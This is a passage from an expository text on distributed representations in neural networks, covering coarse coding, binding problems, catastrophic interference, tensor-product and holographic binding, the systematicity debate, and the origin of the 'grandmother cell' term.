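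Sullins compared coarse coding with another method that saves units by keeping a fine scale for each parameter and using one coarse grid to record which values belong together. The numbers of points the two methods could hold before errors appeared differed by at most a factor of four. Sullins suggested that the loss of capacity depends much more on how far a code reduces the number of units than on the method. Noise also causes errors, because a blurred measurement spreads votes over neighboring cells, and no threshold can then activate all the correct coarse cells and none of the wrong ones.

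Neighboring points also share most of their active units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. This is usually right for positions in space but can be wrong for spelling. In an example from the 1986 chapter, "wig" and "leg" are words, while "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose each letter has its own unit, and a decision unit should fire only for words. The two words together contain the same letters as the two nonwords, so their combined input to the decision unit is the same whatever the weights are, and no threshold can have both words above it and both nonwords below. Adding a unit for the pair "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem. Such units respond to combinations of letters and need not be specific to one word.

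### Words that share their units

Sets of words can replace the circles when a network represents words, which have no position in a space. If one active unit stands for the words that begin with HE and another for the words that contain at least two T's, the represented word must belong to both sets. With enough sets, only one word belongs to all of them.

Hinton and colleagues tested this idea on the link between the spelling of simple words and their meaning. This link is a hard case for shared units because it is largely arbitrary, so two words with similar spellings may need quite different effects. Their network has three layers, the first representing letters in their positions, the second made up of word-set units, and the third representing elements of meaning, which the chapter calls sememes. A word-set unit switches on for any word in its set and sends a signal to every sememe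 that occurs in the meaning of any of those words. A sememe fires only if it receives a signal from every active word-set unit.

All the correct sememes fire, because the word itself belongs to every active set. A wrong sememe also fires if each active set happens to contain some other word that has it. How often this happens depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the proportion of words whose meaning includes a given sememe.
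- *u* is the number of word-set units that each word switches on.
- *w* is the number of words in each set.

Besides the current word, each active set contains *w* − 1 others. The probability that none of them has a given wrong sememe, so that this unit sends it no signal, is

i = (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹

The sememe fires by mistake only if all *u* units send it a signal, which has the probability

f = (1 − i)ᵘ

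The number of words multiplied by *u* equals the number of word-set units multiplied by *w*, because both count the same memberships. The network therefore has *w*/*u* times as many words as word-set units. With *p* = 0.01 and *u* = 100, the chapter gives these error rates:

| Words in each set (*w*) | Words for every word-set unit (*w*/*u*) | Chance that a wrong sememe fires (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
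| 100 | 1 | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 200 | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 400 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 800 | 8 | 0.97 |

In an example with 1,000 sememes, each word has about ten of them. With twice as many words as word-set units, a wrong sememe appears about once in 2,000 words, even though each unit is shared by 200 words. But with four times as many words as units, about 160 wrong sememes appear alongside the ten correct ones. The middle layer can thus represent more words than it has units, although only one word is active at a time.

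The failure at four words per unit is partly due to the large number of active units. With *u* = 100, each set has to contain 400 words, and an active unit sends signals to 98 percent of the sememes, so it rules out almost none of them. If each word activates only ten units, the sets shrink to 40 words, each unit signals about a third of the sememes, and *f* falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The connections from word sets to sememes form an associative net, which works best with about half of its switches on. For four words per unit, this means about 17 active units per word.

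The elements of meaning, or sememes, must be sparse too. If each sememe occurs in a fifth of all words instead of a hundredth, the network fails even with as many word-set units as words. With ten active units for each word, a wrong sememe then fires 24 percent of the time. As in the Associative Net, lowering the threshold to allow for missing connections causes more errors. Alternatively, each word-set unit can veto the sememes that none of its words has. A missing veto then does little harm if other units veto the same sememe.

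### A trained network and its mistakes

The word sets and connections in this calculation are fixed, but Hinton and colleagues also trained a network that learned its own. It had 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units, and it learned 20 three-letter words. Each word's meaning was a random set of sememes, each included with a probability of 0.2. Connections among the sememe units helped the network settle on familiar combinations.

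After long training, the network produced exactly the right sememes 99.9 percent of the time, much better than the formula would have predicted. If each word switched on five units and each unit served five words, for example, each wrong sememe would fire 7 percent of the time, giving between one and two wrong sememes per word. Training avoided most of these errors by adjusting individual weights, and the connections between sememes suppressed combinations that did not belong to any word.

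However, the network used 20 word-set units for 20 words, as many as a local code with one unit per word would have needed. The simulation therefore shows that units can share words successfully, but not that sharing increases capacity.

Damaging the network showed how it differed from a local code. Removing any one word-set unit usually made several words slightly less reliable, but no word was lost completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. A local code with 20 units that lost one would always fail on one word and never on the others, making 500 errors in 10,000 tests spread evenly over the words.

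In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. With a unit missing, the sememes received incomplete input, and the connections among them sometimes filled in the wrong familiar meaning. Hinton and his coauthors compared this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, in which a person may see the word "peach" and say "apricot". In the network, a roughly correct input is enough to bring up a similar meaning, so the person may not have to recognize "peach" first, as such errors seem to require. The simulation shows that this explanation could work, but it does not test the explanation against patients, and its random meanings resembled one another only by chance.

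In another test, the researchers added noise to every connection of the word-set units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. The starting figure was slightly lower than before because the network had less time to settle. During retraining, the network improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy in its original training. When the researchers left a few words out of the retraining, those words also improved considerably, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. All the words used the same weights, so retraining some of them removed noise that affected the others. Hinton and his coauthors called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations, because retraining one word could not repair another if each had its own unit.

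### Learning which things should share a unit

Sharing units is useful only if the right things are grouped together. A person can choose the groups, but Hinton and Sejnowski showed that a network can also find them, using an artificial world where objects always occur in pairs. The first object is one of eight, A to H, and the second is one of another eight, S to Z. If the first is from A to D, the second is from S to V nine times out of ten, and if the first is from E to H, the second is from W to Z equally often.

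Each object had its own unit, and two extra units connected the two sides. After the network had seen 5,000 pairs, one extra unit responded to A, B, C and D, the other responded to W, X, Y and Z, and the two inhibited each other. All eight objects on each side were equally common and had no built-in similarity, so the network grouped A to D only because they had the same kind of partner.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied the same idea to people in two family trees. The network learned to answer questions such as who Colin's father is through back-propagation, which works backward from errors in the output to determine how to change each weight. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about who resembled whom. In the patterns the network learned, a person's family and generation varied independently. The network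 could also answer some questions it had not been trained on.

These networks handled one word, pair or question at a time. Other models kept several symbols active at once in the same coarsely tuned units. In *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988) analyzed mathematically how many symbols such a memory can hold.

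## What fails when patterns share units

Most of the networks described so far recall one item at a time and learn all their items together. If several items are active at once, their patterns can merge into a mixture that no later stage can separate. If a network learns its items one after another, the new ones can erase the old. Both problems come from overlap between patterns, but they have different remedies.

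### Which features belong together

Suppose a network represents a dot's position with one set of units for horizontal position and another for vertical. A dot at (2, 5) switches on the units x = 2 and y = 5. A second dot at (7, 3) adds x = 7 and y = 3. Dots at (2, 3) and (7, 5) would switch on the same four units. If the number of dots is also unknown, any three of these four positions, or all four, would fit the activity too, for a total of seven possible scenes. With five dots in different rows and columns, the active x and y units can be paired in 120 ways.

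This is the binding problem. O'Reilly and Busby's *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* describes the same problem for units that respond to colors and shapes. A red triangle with a blue square activates the same units as a red square with a blue triangle. People sometimes confuse the two when they see a scene only briefly. Both examples are cases of von der Malsburg's "superposition catastrophe".

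Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the difficulty to the lack of any way to express relations between active cells in conventional brain theory. He proposed using the timing of their signals. The units x = 2 and y = 5 could fire together, followed a few milliseconds later by x = 7 and y = 3. Over a tenth of a second, all four units would be equally active, but a downstream unit that responds only to simultaneous signals could tell the two dots apart. In his theory, synapses also switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, depending on whether the two cells' signals are correlated. This briefly connects cells that represent the same object, without any lasting change.

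Timing can keep only a few objects apart. If the cells for each object fire every 25 milliseconds, and the firings for different objects must be at least 5 milliseconds apart, at most five objects fit. This scheme requires less than the neural hologram, which needed one frequency and fixed phases throughout, because only the cells for the same object have to fire together. But these cells may be far apart and have no direct connection, and it is unclear in most models how they would stay synchronized for several seconds.

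O'Reilly and Busby prefer units that respond to combinations of features. Giving every combination its own unit would soon require too many units, but a unit can respond to several combinations and still be useful. In their example, three colors and three shapes each have their own unit, and a scene contains two objects that differ in both color and shape. One extra unit responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Together with the six color and shape units, it distinguishes all 18 possible scenes. It is active for a red circle with a green square, for instance, but not for a red square with a green circle.

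O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to learn such combinations. It was shown two objects on a four-by-four grid and answered questions about what they were, where they were and how they were arranged. The network had 200 units between input and output, and there were 62,400 possible scenes. After training on about a quarter of them, its error rate was about 5 percent when familiar objects appeared in new places. For objects left out of training, the error rate leveled off at about 15 percent. O'Reilly and Busby do not think such units solve the whole problem in the cortex, and they expect attention to help too by selecting one object at a time.

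### False symbols in a shared memory

In *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985), Touretzky and Hinton used combination units in a network that applies rules to symbols. Its facts are triples of letters, such as (F A B), and a rule replaces certain triples with others. An alphabet of 25 letters allows 15,625 triples, but the network's working memory has only 2,000 units. Each unit has a random list of six letters for each of the three positions, and responds to a triple if every letter is on the list for its position. Each unit therefore responds to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples, and each triple switches on about 28 units.

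The network stores a triple by switching on all its units, and a triple counts as present if nearly all of them are active. Two unrelated triples share less than one unit on average, so a few can be active together without confusion. To use one of them, the network copies the activity to a second group of 2,000 units. These inhibit one another until only about 28 remain active, enough for one triple. Touretzky and Hinton ran the system successfully with about six rules and between two and six triples in memory.

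As more triples are stored in the memory, false ones appear. Suppose a memory has six units, and symbol A uses units 1, 2 and 3, symbol B uses 3, 4 and 5, and symbol C uses 2, 3 and 4. Storing A and B switches on every unit of C, so C seems to be present even if it was never stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call such a false symbol a ghost. Nobody can tell from the active units whether C is a ghost, because storing it would have changed nothing. A and B must have been stored, since only A uses unit 1 and only B uses unit 5.

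The simplest of their analyses assigns each of *N* units to each symbol at random, with probability *s*. After *k* symbols have entered the memory, a unit is still off with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A unit rules out another symbol if it belongs to that symbol and is off, which has probability *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ. The symbol is a ghost if none of the *N* units rules it out. With α possible symbols, the chance of at least one ghost is therefore about

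P = α[1 − s(1 − s)ᵏ]ᴺ

If *s* is too small, a symbol has too few units to protect it, and if *s* is too large, the memory fills up quickly. The best value is 1/(*k* + 1). When *k* is large, this gives

k ≈ 0.368N / ln(α/P)

For a 1 percent chance of a ghost, the formula gives these capacities:

| Units | Possible symbols | Symbols active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | about 60 |
| 2,000 | 15,625 | about 51 |
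| 2,000 | 1,000,000 | about 40 |
| 4,000 | 15,625 | about 103 |

The number of symbols that can be active at once grows in proportion to the number of units and depends little on how many possible symbols there are. With only 2,000 possible symbols, though, a local code would be far better, because all of them could be active at once without error.

When Rosenfeld and Touretzky filled the working memory of Touretzky and Hinton's system with random triples, it held 48 at this error rate, compared with the predicted 51. Similar triples cause errors when far fewer are stored. If the memory holds ten triples that begin with F A, about 95 percent of the units for any other triple beginning with F A are also active. Each of the 15 other F A triples then has roughly a one in four chance of being a ghost.

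Sharing is not even the most economical method here. Rosenfeld and Touretzky compare it with a memory divided into separate slots, each of which holds one symbol as a binary code together with its complement. A triple needs 14 binary digits, or 28 units with the complement, so 2,000 units provide 71 slots and never produce a ghost. The disadvantage is that a symbol has a different pattern of active units in each slot, and finding it means searching them all. In the shared memory, a symbol always has the same units, so a rule can be connected to them directly. (Paul Smolensky showed that the shared version is a special case of tensor products, an algebraic method of binding.)

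### Networks that learn selective units

People designed the codes in these memories. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) investigated which code a network learns when it has to keep several words active in the same units. They adapted Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's 2006 model of short-term memory, which received letters one at a time, held them in 200 hidden units (units between input and output) and then reproduced the list. Botvinick and Plaut reported that their model used distributed representations, which suggested that overlapping patterns need not cause a catastrophe.

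The 2014 network had to hold several words at once, without regard to their order. Bowers and his coauthors examined its hidden units one by one, much as physiologists record from single neurons. Some units had become selective for one letter or one word. For example, one hidden unit responded selectively to "cot" (Bowers, 2017, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*). The more words the network had to keep active at once, the more selective units it learned. The researchers suggested that neurons in the cortex might be selective for the same reason, since the cortex also has to hold several things at once.

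One objection to selective units was that they should handle new inputs badly. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, using words made of an opening consonant, a vowel and a final consonant. Ten choices for each gave 1,000 possible words. A network trained on 30 of them failed almost completely on lists of new words, while one trained on 300 recalled such lists very well. The networks that succeeded with new words had learned selective units. This is less surprising if the units are selective for single sounds, because a new word is a new combination of familiar sounds. Such a code is local for sounds but distributed for words, by Hinton's definition.

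Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university, Martin (2021) found that raising the risk of a superposition catastrophe did not produce more highly selective units. Martin also found that removing a unit rarely did the most harm to the class for which it was most selective, so a unit that responds mainly to "cot" may matter more for something else. In *Grandmother cells*, Thomas and French (2016) accept that highly selective neurons exist in the brain but also doubt that recognition depends on them.

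The training may also have made the task too easy, because the networks of Bowers and Martin practiced with several items active together. Their success does not show that they could combine items learned separately, as people do when they first imagine an apple on top of a car. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani tested this ability in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, and standard networks without feedback failed. Selective units are one way to avoid the catastrophe, but the evidence that the catastrophe causes networks to learn them is mixed.

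### When new learning erases old

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network simple addition in two stages. It first practiced the single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then it practiced only the sums that include a 2. It began to get the old sums wrong almost at once, and had lost most of them by the time it learned the new ones. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Children learn addition in a similar order without forgetting so drastically.

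The earlier example of apes and onions shows how it happens. Once the network had learned that chimpanzees like onions, their four units, two of them shared by all apes, each had a weight of 0.25, and the reading for gorillas was 0.5. Suppose the network now learns that gorillas do not like onions, without going back to the first fact. It has to lower the weights of all four gorilla units by 0.125 to bring their reading down to 0. Two of these are the shared units, so the reading for chimpanzees drops from 1 to 0.75. In general, if *a* is the old pattern and *b* the new one,

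change in old reading = change in new reading × (a · b)/(b · b)

Only orthogonal patterns would leave the old fact untouched.

The weights can store both facts. If training keeps alternating between them, the weights settle at 1/6 for the shared units, 1/3 for the chimpanzee units and −1/6 for the gorilla units, and both readings are exactly right. The forgetting therefore comes from the order of learning. McCloskey and Cohen's network also had hidden units, so new learning changed the patterns as well as the weights that read them.

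In 1991, Robert French proposed activation sharpening, a method for reducing the overlap between hidden patterns. For each item, the network raises the activity of the few most active hidden units and lowers the rest, then adjusts the incoming weights to make the change last. French measured overlap by taking the smaller activity at each unit and averaging, so two items with the hidden patterns (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.4. If the most active unit in each pattern moves halfway to 1 and the others halfway to 0, the patterns become (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1), and the overlap falls to 0.2. Networks with sharpened patterns forgot less. Kanerva's memory activates only a few of its many locations, which gives it the same protection until it is nearly full. But reducing overlap also reduces generalization from one item to another.

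James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain avoids this compromise by having two memory systems. In one of their examples, a network already trained on facts about various animals had to learn that a penguin is a bird that swims but cannot fly. When trained on only the new facts, it learned them quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When the new facts were interleaved with the old ones, it learned more slowly but retained its earlier learning. On their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new events in sparse patterns that hardly overlap. It then reactivates these patterns repeatedly, so that the cortex can learn the events gradually among older memories. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories but spares old ones.

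Bowers and colleagues accept that sparse patterns help the hippocampus learn quickly, but they question whether the cortex needs distributed representations to generalize. Their own networks generalized with selective units. Interleaving old and new items helps in either case, because it protects any code in which those items share weights.

### Overlap is only part of forgetting

Networks still forget in this way, and researchers have begun to study the problem in terms of features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat each feature as a direction with a length, which is the strength of the feature. New learning can turn the direction toward other features, which increases overlap, or shorten it, which they call fading. They measure the room that a feature has left by its allocated capacity:

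Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, and the sum covers all features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. The three colors in two units, at 120 degrees to one another, each have a capacity of 0.67. If blue's vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.33, while red and green rise to 0.76, although no direction has changed.

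A feature can also keep its full capacity but become unusable to later layers if its direction changes and they keep reading the old one. New read-out weights can repair this, but later layers cannot restore lost capacity. In a simple model, Masip and colleagues found the least forgetting when two tasks used entirely different features, and the most when the same features were active in both tasks but the new task gave them a conflicting role or no role.

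Masip and colleagues then trained an image network on five pairs of object classes in turn, with a separate output for each pair. Accuracy on the earlier pairs dropped, but the most important features mainly became weaker, and the overlap among them changed little. When they built new read-outs from the features' current directions, accuracy recovered for the first pair but barely improved for the others, as expected if those features had become weak. Overlap was higher when the network had to choose among all the classes. The experiment was small, and the tool that identified the features only approximates them.

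Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used artificial data in which they knew every feature. They trained their network on each new task interleaved with some old examples. Sparser features overlapped more, as the modern superposition hypothesis predicts, but they were not always forgotten. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most strength, while strong ones remained fairly stable even when they shared their directions with many others. Wasilewski and colleagues measured the strength of features, not the network's performance on old tasks. Each task also had its own features, so the experiment excluded the conflicts over shared features that did the most damage in Masip and colleagues' model.

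## Binding with tensor products and convolution

"Mary sees John" and "John sees Mary" contain the same words, so a network that represents a sentence by switching on the patterns for its words will represent both in the same way. This is the binding problem again, and language makes it harder because one sentence can be part of another, as in "Bill thinks that Mary sees John".

### Why a set of features is not a sentence

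In their 1988 article *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this difficulty to attack connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts are built like sentences, from parts that keep their meaning in new combinations. On this view, mental processes can respond to the form of a thought, just as a machine with the rule "from P and Q, write P" can apply it to any two statements, however long. A network can infer "A" from "A and B" if the node for "A and B" excites the node for "A". But the node for "A" is not part of the node for "A and B", and the connection between them doesn't help the network infer "C" from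 "C and D".

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered an obvious reply, giving "John" a different feature for each role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient. This works for one sentence but can fail when a thought combines two. The set for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" also contains Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, which makes it the same as the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary, would remove the confusion, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences.

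They accepted that a network could imitate an ordinary symbol-processing computer, but argued that connectionism would then describe the mind's hardware without changing the theory of thought.

### Multiplying roles by fillers

Paul Smolensky developed a method of binding as a response to this argument. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents a sentence by its roles, such as agent and patient, and the fillers of those roles. Each role and each filler is a pattern of activity. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in the other, and each product is the activity of its own binding unit. The resulting table of products is the tensor product of the two patterns. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

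S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Four numbers per pattern are enough for a small example, which leaves out the verb:

- agent: (½, ½, ½, −½)
- patient: (½, ½, −½, ½)
- Mary: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- John: (1, −1, 1, −1)

For "Mary sees John", the sixteen binding units have these activities:

| | Role unit 1 | Role unit 2 | Role unit 3 | Role unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
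| Name unit 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Name unit 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product of each row with the agent pattern recovers the agent, (1, 1, −1, −1), which is Mary. The patient pattern gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which is John. Without the multiplication, the two names would add up to (2, 0, 0, −2) whether Mary was looking at John or John was looking at Mary.

Tensor product binding uses the same arithmetic as Kohonen's correlation matrix, with roles as keys and fillers as data. As Smolensky points out, the binding units correspond to the connections of such a memory. But their values are activities rather than weights, so the sentence is a pattern of activity that other units can process as a whole. Several bindings can be active in the same units without a superposition catastrophe, because each filler is first multiplied by its role.

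Crosstalk works as it does in Kohonen's memory, and the example has none because its two roles are orthogonal. When roles overlap, suitable read-out patterns can remove the crosstalk as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. With *N* role units, at most *N* patterns can meet this condition. Smolensky also considered random role patterns of length 1, which can be any number. With 100 role units, two of these patterns overlap by about 0.08 on average, and the sizes of the unwanted contributions add up to the size of the correct one at about 13 bindings. This limit on bindings grows with the square root of *N*. Smolensky calls it very conservative because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

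Tensor product binding needs many more units as structures become more deeply nested. If every pattern has 100 numbers, one binding takes 10,000 units. In "Bill thinks that Mary sees John", John is the patient of Mary's seeing, which is itself the object of Bill's thinking. Binding John to both roles takes a million units, and a further level of nesting takes 100 million. Bindings at different depths also have different sizes, so they cannot simply be added together.

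### Folding the table into a vector

Convolution makes a table of products smaller by adding up its diagonals. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, counts the Correlograph of 1969 among the memories based on it. The psychologists Bennet Murdock and Janet Metcalfe Eich both published convolution models in 1982. Such memories store each association as the convolution of two item vectors and add the associations into a single trace. Correlating the trace with one item of a pair recalls the other. Murdock later stored lists in a trace that contained each item and its convolution with the next. Recall started with the strongest item and used each item as the cue for the next, but it could fail on lists with repeated items.

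Ordinary convolution still makes vectors longer. A four-by-four table has seven diagonals, so two vectors of four numbers produce one of seven, and convolving that with a third vector produces ten. Metcalfe Eich cut off the outer numbers, while Murdock treated the vectors as infinitely long. Tony Plate, whose first paper on the subject appeared in 1991, used circular convolution instead. Its diagonals wrap around the edge of the table, so the result is exactly as long as the vectors that went in. If the positions are numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, the convolution of *c* and *x* is

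(c ⊛ x)ⱼ = Σₖ cₖxⱼ₋ₖ

where a position below 0 continues from the other end. Applied to the table for "Mary sees John", this reduces sixteen numbers to four. The first is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the whole trace is (−2, 2, 0, 0). For "John sees Mary" it is (2, 0, 0, −2).

To recover a filler, one convolves the trace with the approximate inverse of its role, which Plate writes with a star. It has the same first number as the role and the others in reverse order, so the inverse of the agent pattern is (½, −½, ½, ½). The result is a noisy version of the filler. A clean-up memory, which holds every vector the system knows, then compares it with all of them and returns the closest. Suppose the clean-up memory also knows a Sally, (1, 1, 1, 1):

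| Role | Result of unbinding | Dot product with Mary | With John | With Sally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | (0, 2, −2, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Patient | (0, 0, 2, −2) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Neither result exactly matches a name, but the closest name is correct both times. These vectors were chosen to work with only four numbers each. Random vectors need to be much longer, and Plate's simulations used vectors of 512 or 1,024 numbers.

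In one of these simulations, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as

eat + agent ⊛ Mark + object ⊛ fish

scaled to a length of about 1. The people had similar vectors, because each was the sum of a vector for "being", one for "person" and one for the individual. Unbinding the agent gave a dot product of 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. For "John ate", which has no object, unbinding the object gave nothing above 0.07. Similar sentences also had similar vectors, which allows a rough comparison without taking them apart. "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John".

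The vector for a sentence is as long as the vector for a word, so a sentence can fill a role in another sentence. From "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Plate could recover who ate in a single step, but the correct answer, Mark, scored only 0.27, against 0.23 for Paul. It was safer to extract the inner sentence, clean it up and then extract its agent. Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so the agent of an object looks the same as the object of an agent. Using separate role vectors for each verb prevents most of these mix-ups, and rearranging the numbers in one vector before convolving prevents the rest.

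### The hologram's arithmetic without light

Any vector can be written as a sum of regular waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. In this form, circular convolution simply multiplies the two vectors frequency by frequency. The approximate inverse keeps each amplitude and reverses each phase, which makes it the complex conjugate that appears in holography. If *C* and *X* are the values for a role and its filler at one frequency, binding and unbinding give

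C* × CX = |C|²X

A hologram reconstructs the object wave in the same way, as |*B*|²*A*. The other pairs stay scrambled, as they do on the plate. Each number in the trace also depends on every number in the role and the filler, just as each spot on the plate depends on the whole scene.

Recovery is exact, apart from crosstalk, when *C* has an amplitude of 1 at every frequency. This corresponds to an evenly bright reference beam, and both roles in the small example have this property. For other vectors, one could divide by *C* instead of multiplying by its conjugate, but Plate advises against this when the trace contains other items, because dividing by a small amplitude magnifies the noise at that frequency.

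Plate's method needs only multiplication and addition, and the waves are a way of describing the numbers. Unlike Westlake's neural hologram, the method does not depend on the timing of nerve pulses. The mathematics does not establish whether neurons perform these multiplications.

### How many pairs one vector can hold

A trace of 512 numbers only needs to hold enough information to identify its vectors in the vocabulary. It cannot hold accurate copies of several vectors that are each 512 numbers long. Identifying three pairs of items from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes about 60 bits, and the clean-up memory supplies the rest of the information. Plate says this is inefficient, since 512 numbers could store far more than 60 bits.

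Plate calculated capacity for a strict test. Someone who knows the vocabulary but not the cues tries every combination of two vectors and must identify all the stored pairs, with no false ones. For *m* vectors of *n* random numbers and a probability *q* of any error, the number of pairs is at least

k = n / (16 ln(m²/q)) − 2

The true capacity is higher. Plate found that numerical solutions fit

n = 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m/(30q⁴))

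With a 1 percent chance of any error, this formula gives the following vector lengths:

| Vectors in the vocabulary | For 3 pairs | For 6 pairs | For 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 365 | 661 | 1,253 |
| 1 million | 480 | 869 | 1,648 |
| 1 billion | 595 | 1,078 | 2,043 |

The required vector length grows almost in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A space of about 600 dimensions has room for a billion distinguishable vectors if only a few are present at once, although the clean-up memory has to store all billion. Capacity is lower when vectors are similar or when one vector is used in several pairs.

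Most uses are less demanding than Plate's test because the cue is known. Plate's noise figures imply that, with 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 1,024, the cue would retrieve the right partner from among ten pairs more than 99 percent of the time.

A later version with on-off values has a simpler capacity calculation. Kanerva's *Fully Distributed Representation* encodes a record such as "name Pat, sex male, age 66" in 10,000 bits. Every field name and every value is a random string of bits. Binding two strings produces a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and applying the same operation to the result and one of the strings recovers the other. Each bit of the record is the majority value among its bound fields. With three fields, unbinding the record with the string for "name" returns the string for Pat with a quarter of its bits wrong. An unrelated string would differ from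 the result in half of the bits, give or take 0.5 percent, so the clean-up memory can easily identify Pat.

With *K* fields, the proportion of wrong bits is about

0.5 − 0.4/√(K − 0.44)

With 101 fields, 46 percent of the retrieved bits are wrong, which is still eight standard deviations from chance. With 401 fields, 48 percent are wrong, only four standard deviations from chance. A clean-up memory holding a thousand strings would then return the wrong string roughly a quarter of the time. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the ratio of bits to fields, as in Kohonen's linear memory.

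### Did this answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that nobody had indicated how a network could have the power of structured symbols without a separate feature for every combination. Tensor products and convolution make this possible. A network that can bind Mary to the agent role can use the same operation to bind her to the patient role, without new units.

These methods also allow operations that depend on structure. Smolensky proved that a fixed set of weights can remove the first item of any list or extract one branch of any tree. Kanerva combined two correspondences, Pat with Lee and male with female, into a single string. Binding that string to the record for Pat, a 66-year-old man, produced a noisy version of the record for Lee, a 66-year-old woman, without extracting any fields.

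Experiments on people also provide some evidence. Phillips and Halford cite data in which people generalized purely from the structure of a task. In their simulations, networks based on tensor products generalized to the same degree as people, but two common kinds of trained network did not.

The critics objected that only constituents that are actually present can explain what a system does. In a classical symbol system, "Mary" is physically part of "Mary sees John" and can therefore have effects. The trace (−2, 2, 0, 0) has no such part, although Mary can be calculated from it. The critics also wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture. Networks do not have to use tensor products, so one that does may be systematic only because its designer wanted it to be. Defenders replied that classical architectures do not guarantee systematic thought either. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism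 and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution, and *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the challenge facing Smolensky as a dilemma. If a network does not explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of thought, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. The vector methods refute the claim that shared units cannot represent structure. Whether they are an alternative to symbols or a new way of implementing them depends mostly on whether a constituent must be physically present or only recoverable.

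The demonstrations show that a code can hold a sentence, but not that a brain or a trained network would arrive at that code, because people designed the codes. Plate's method involves no learning. It assumes vectors of independent random numbers, and Plate agrees with critics that the senses are unlikely to produce such vectors, so another memory would first have to translate sensory input into them.

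*Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) offers some evidence that training can produce similar operations. Its network received a description of two to four objects, one property at a time, and then a sentence about them as a stream of speech sounds. It had to track which color, shape and size belonged to each object and identify the objects the sentence referred to. After training, it could interpret new sentences and scenes. A simplified version of the network stored the objects with operations from the same family as Plate's and Kanerva's, although the researchers had not supplied the vectors. They concluded that the network had learned its own symbol system, so both sides of the dispute can use it as an example.

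## What recordings from single neurons show

Smolensky, Plate and Kanerva chose the patterns in their models. To find out what kind of code a brain uses, physiologists place a fine electrode next to a neuron and count its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. Local and distributed codes are hard to tell apart this way, because no experiment can test a neuron's response to everything a person knows.

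### Grandmother cells and cardinal cells

*Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a joke that the neurophysiologist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers a red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

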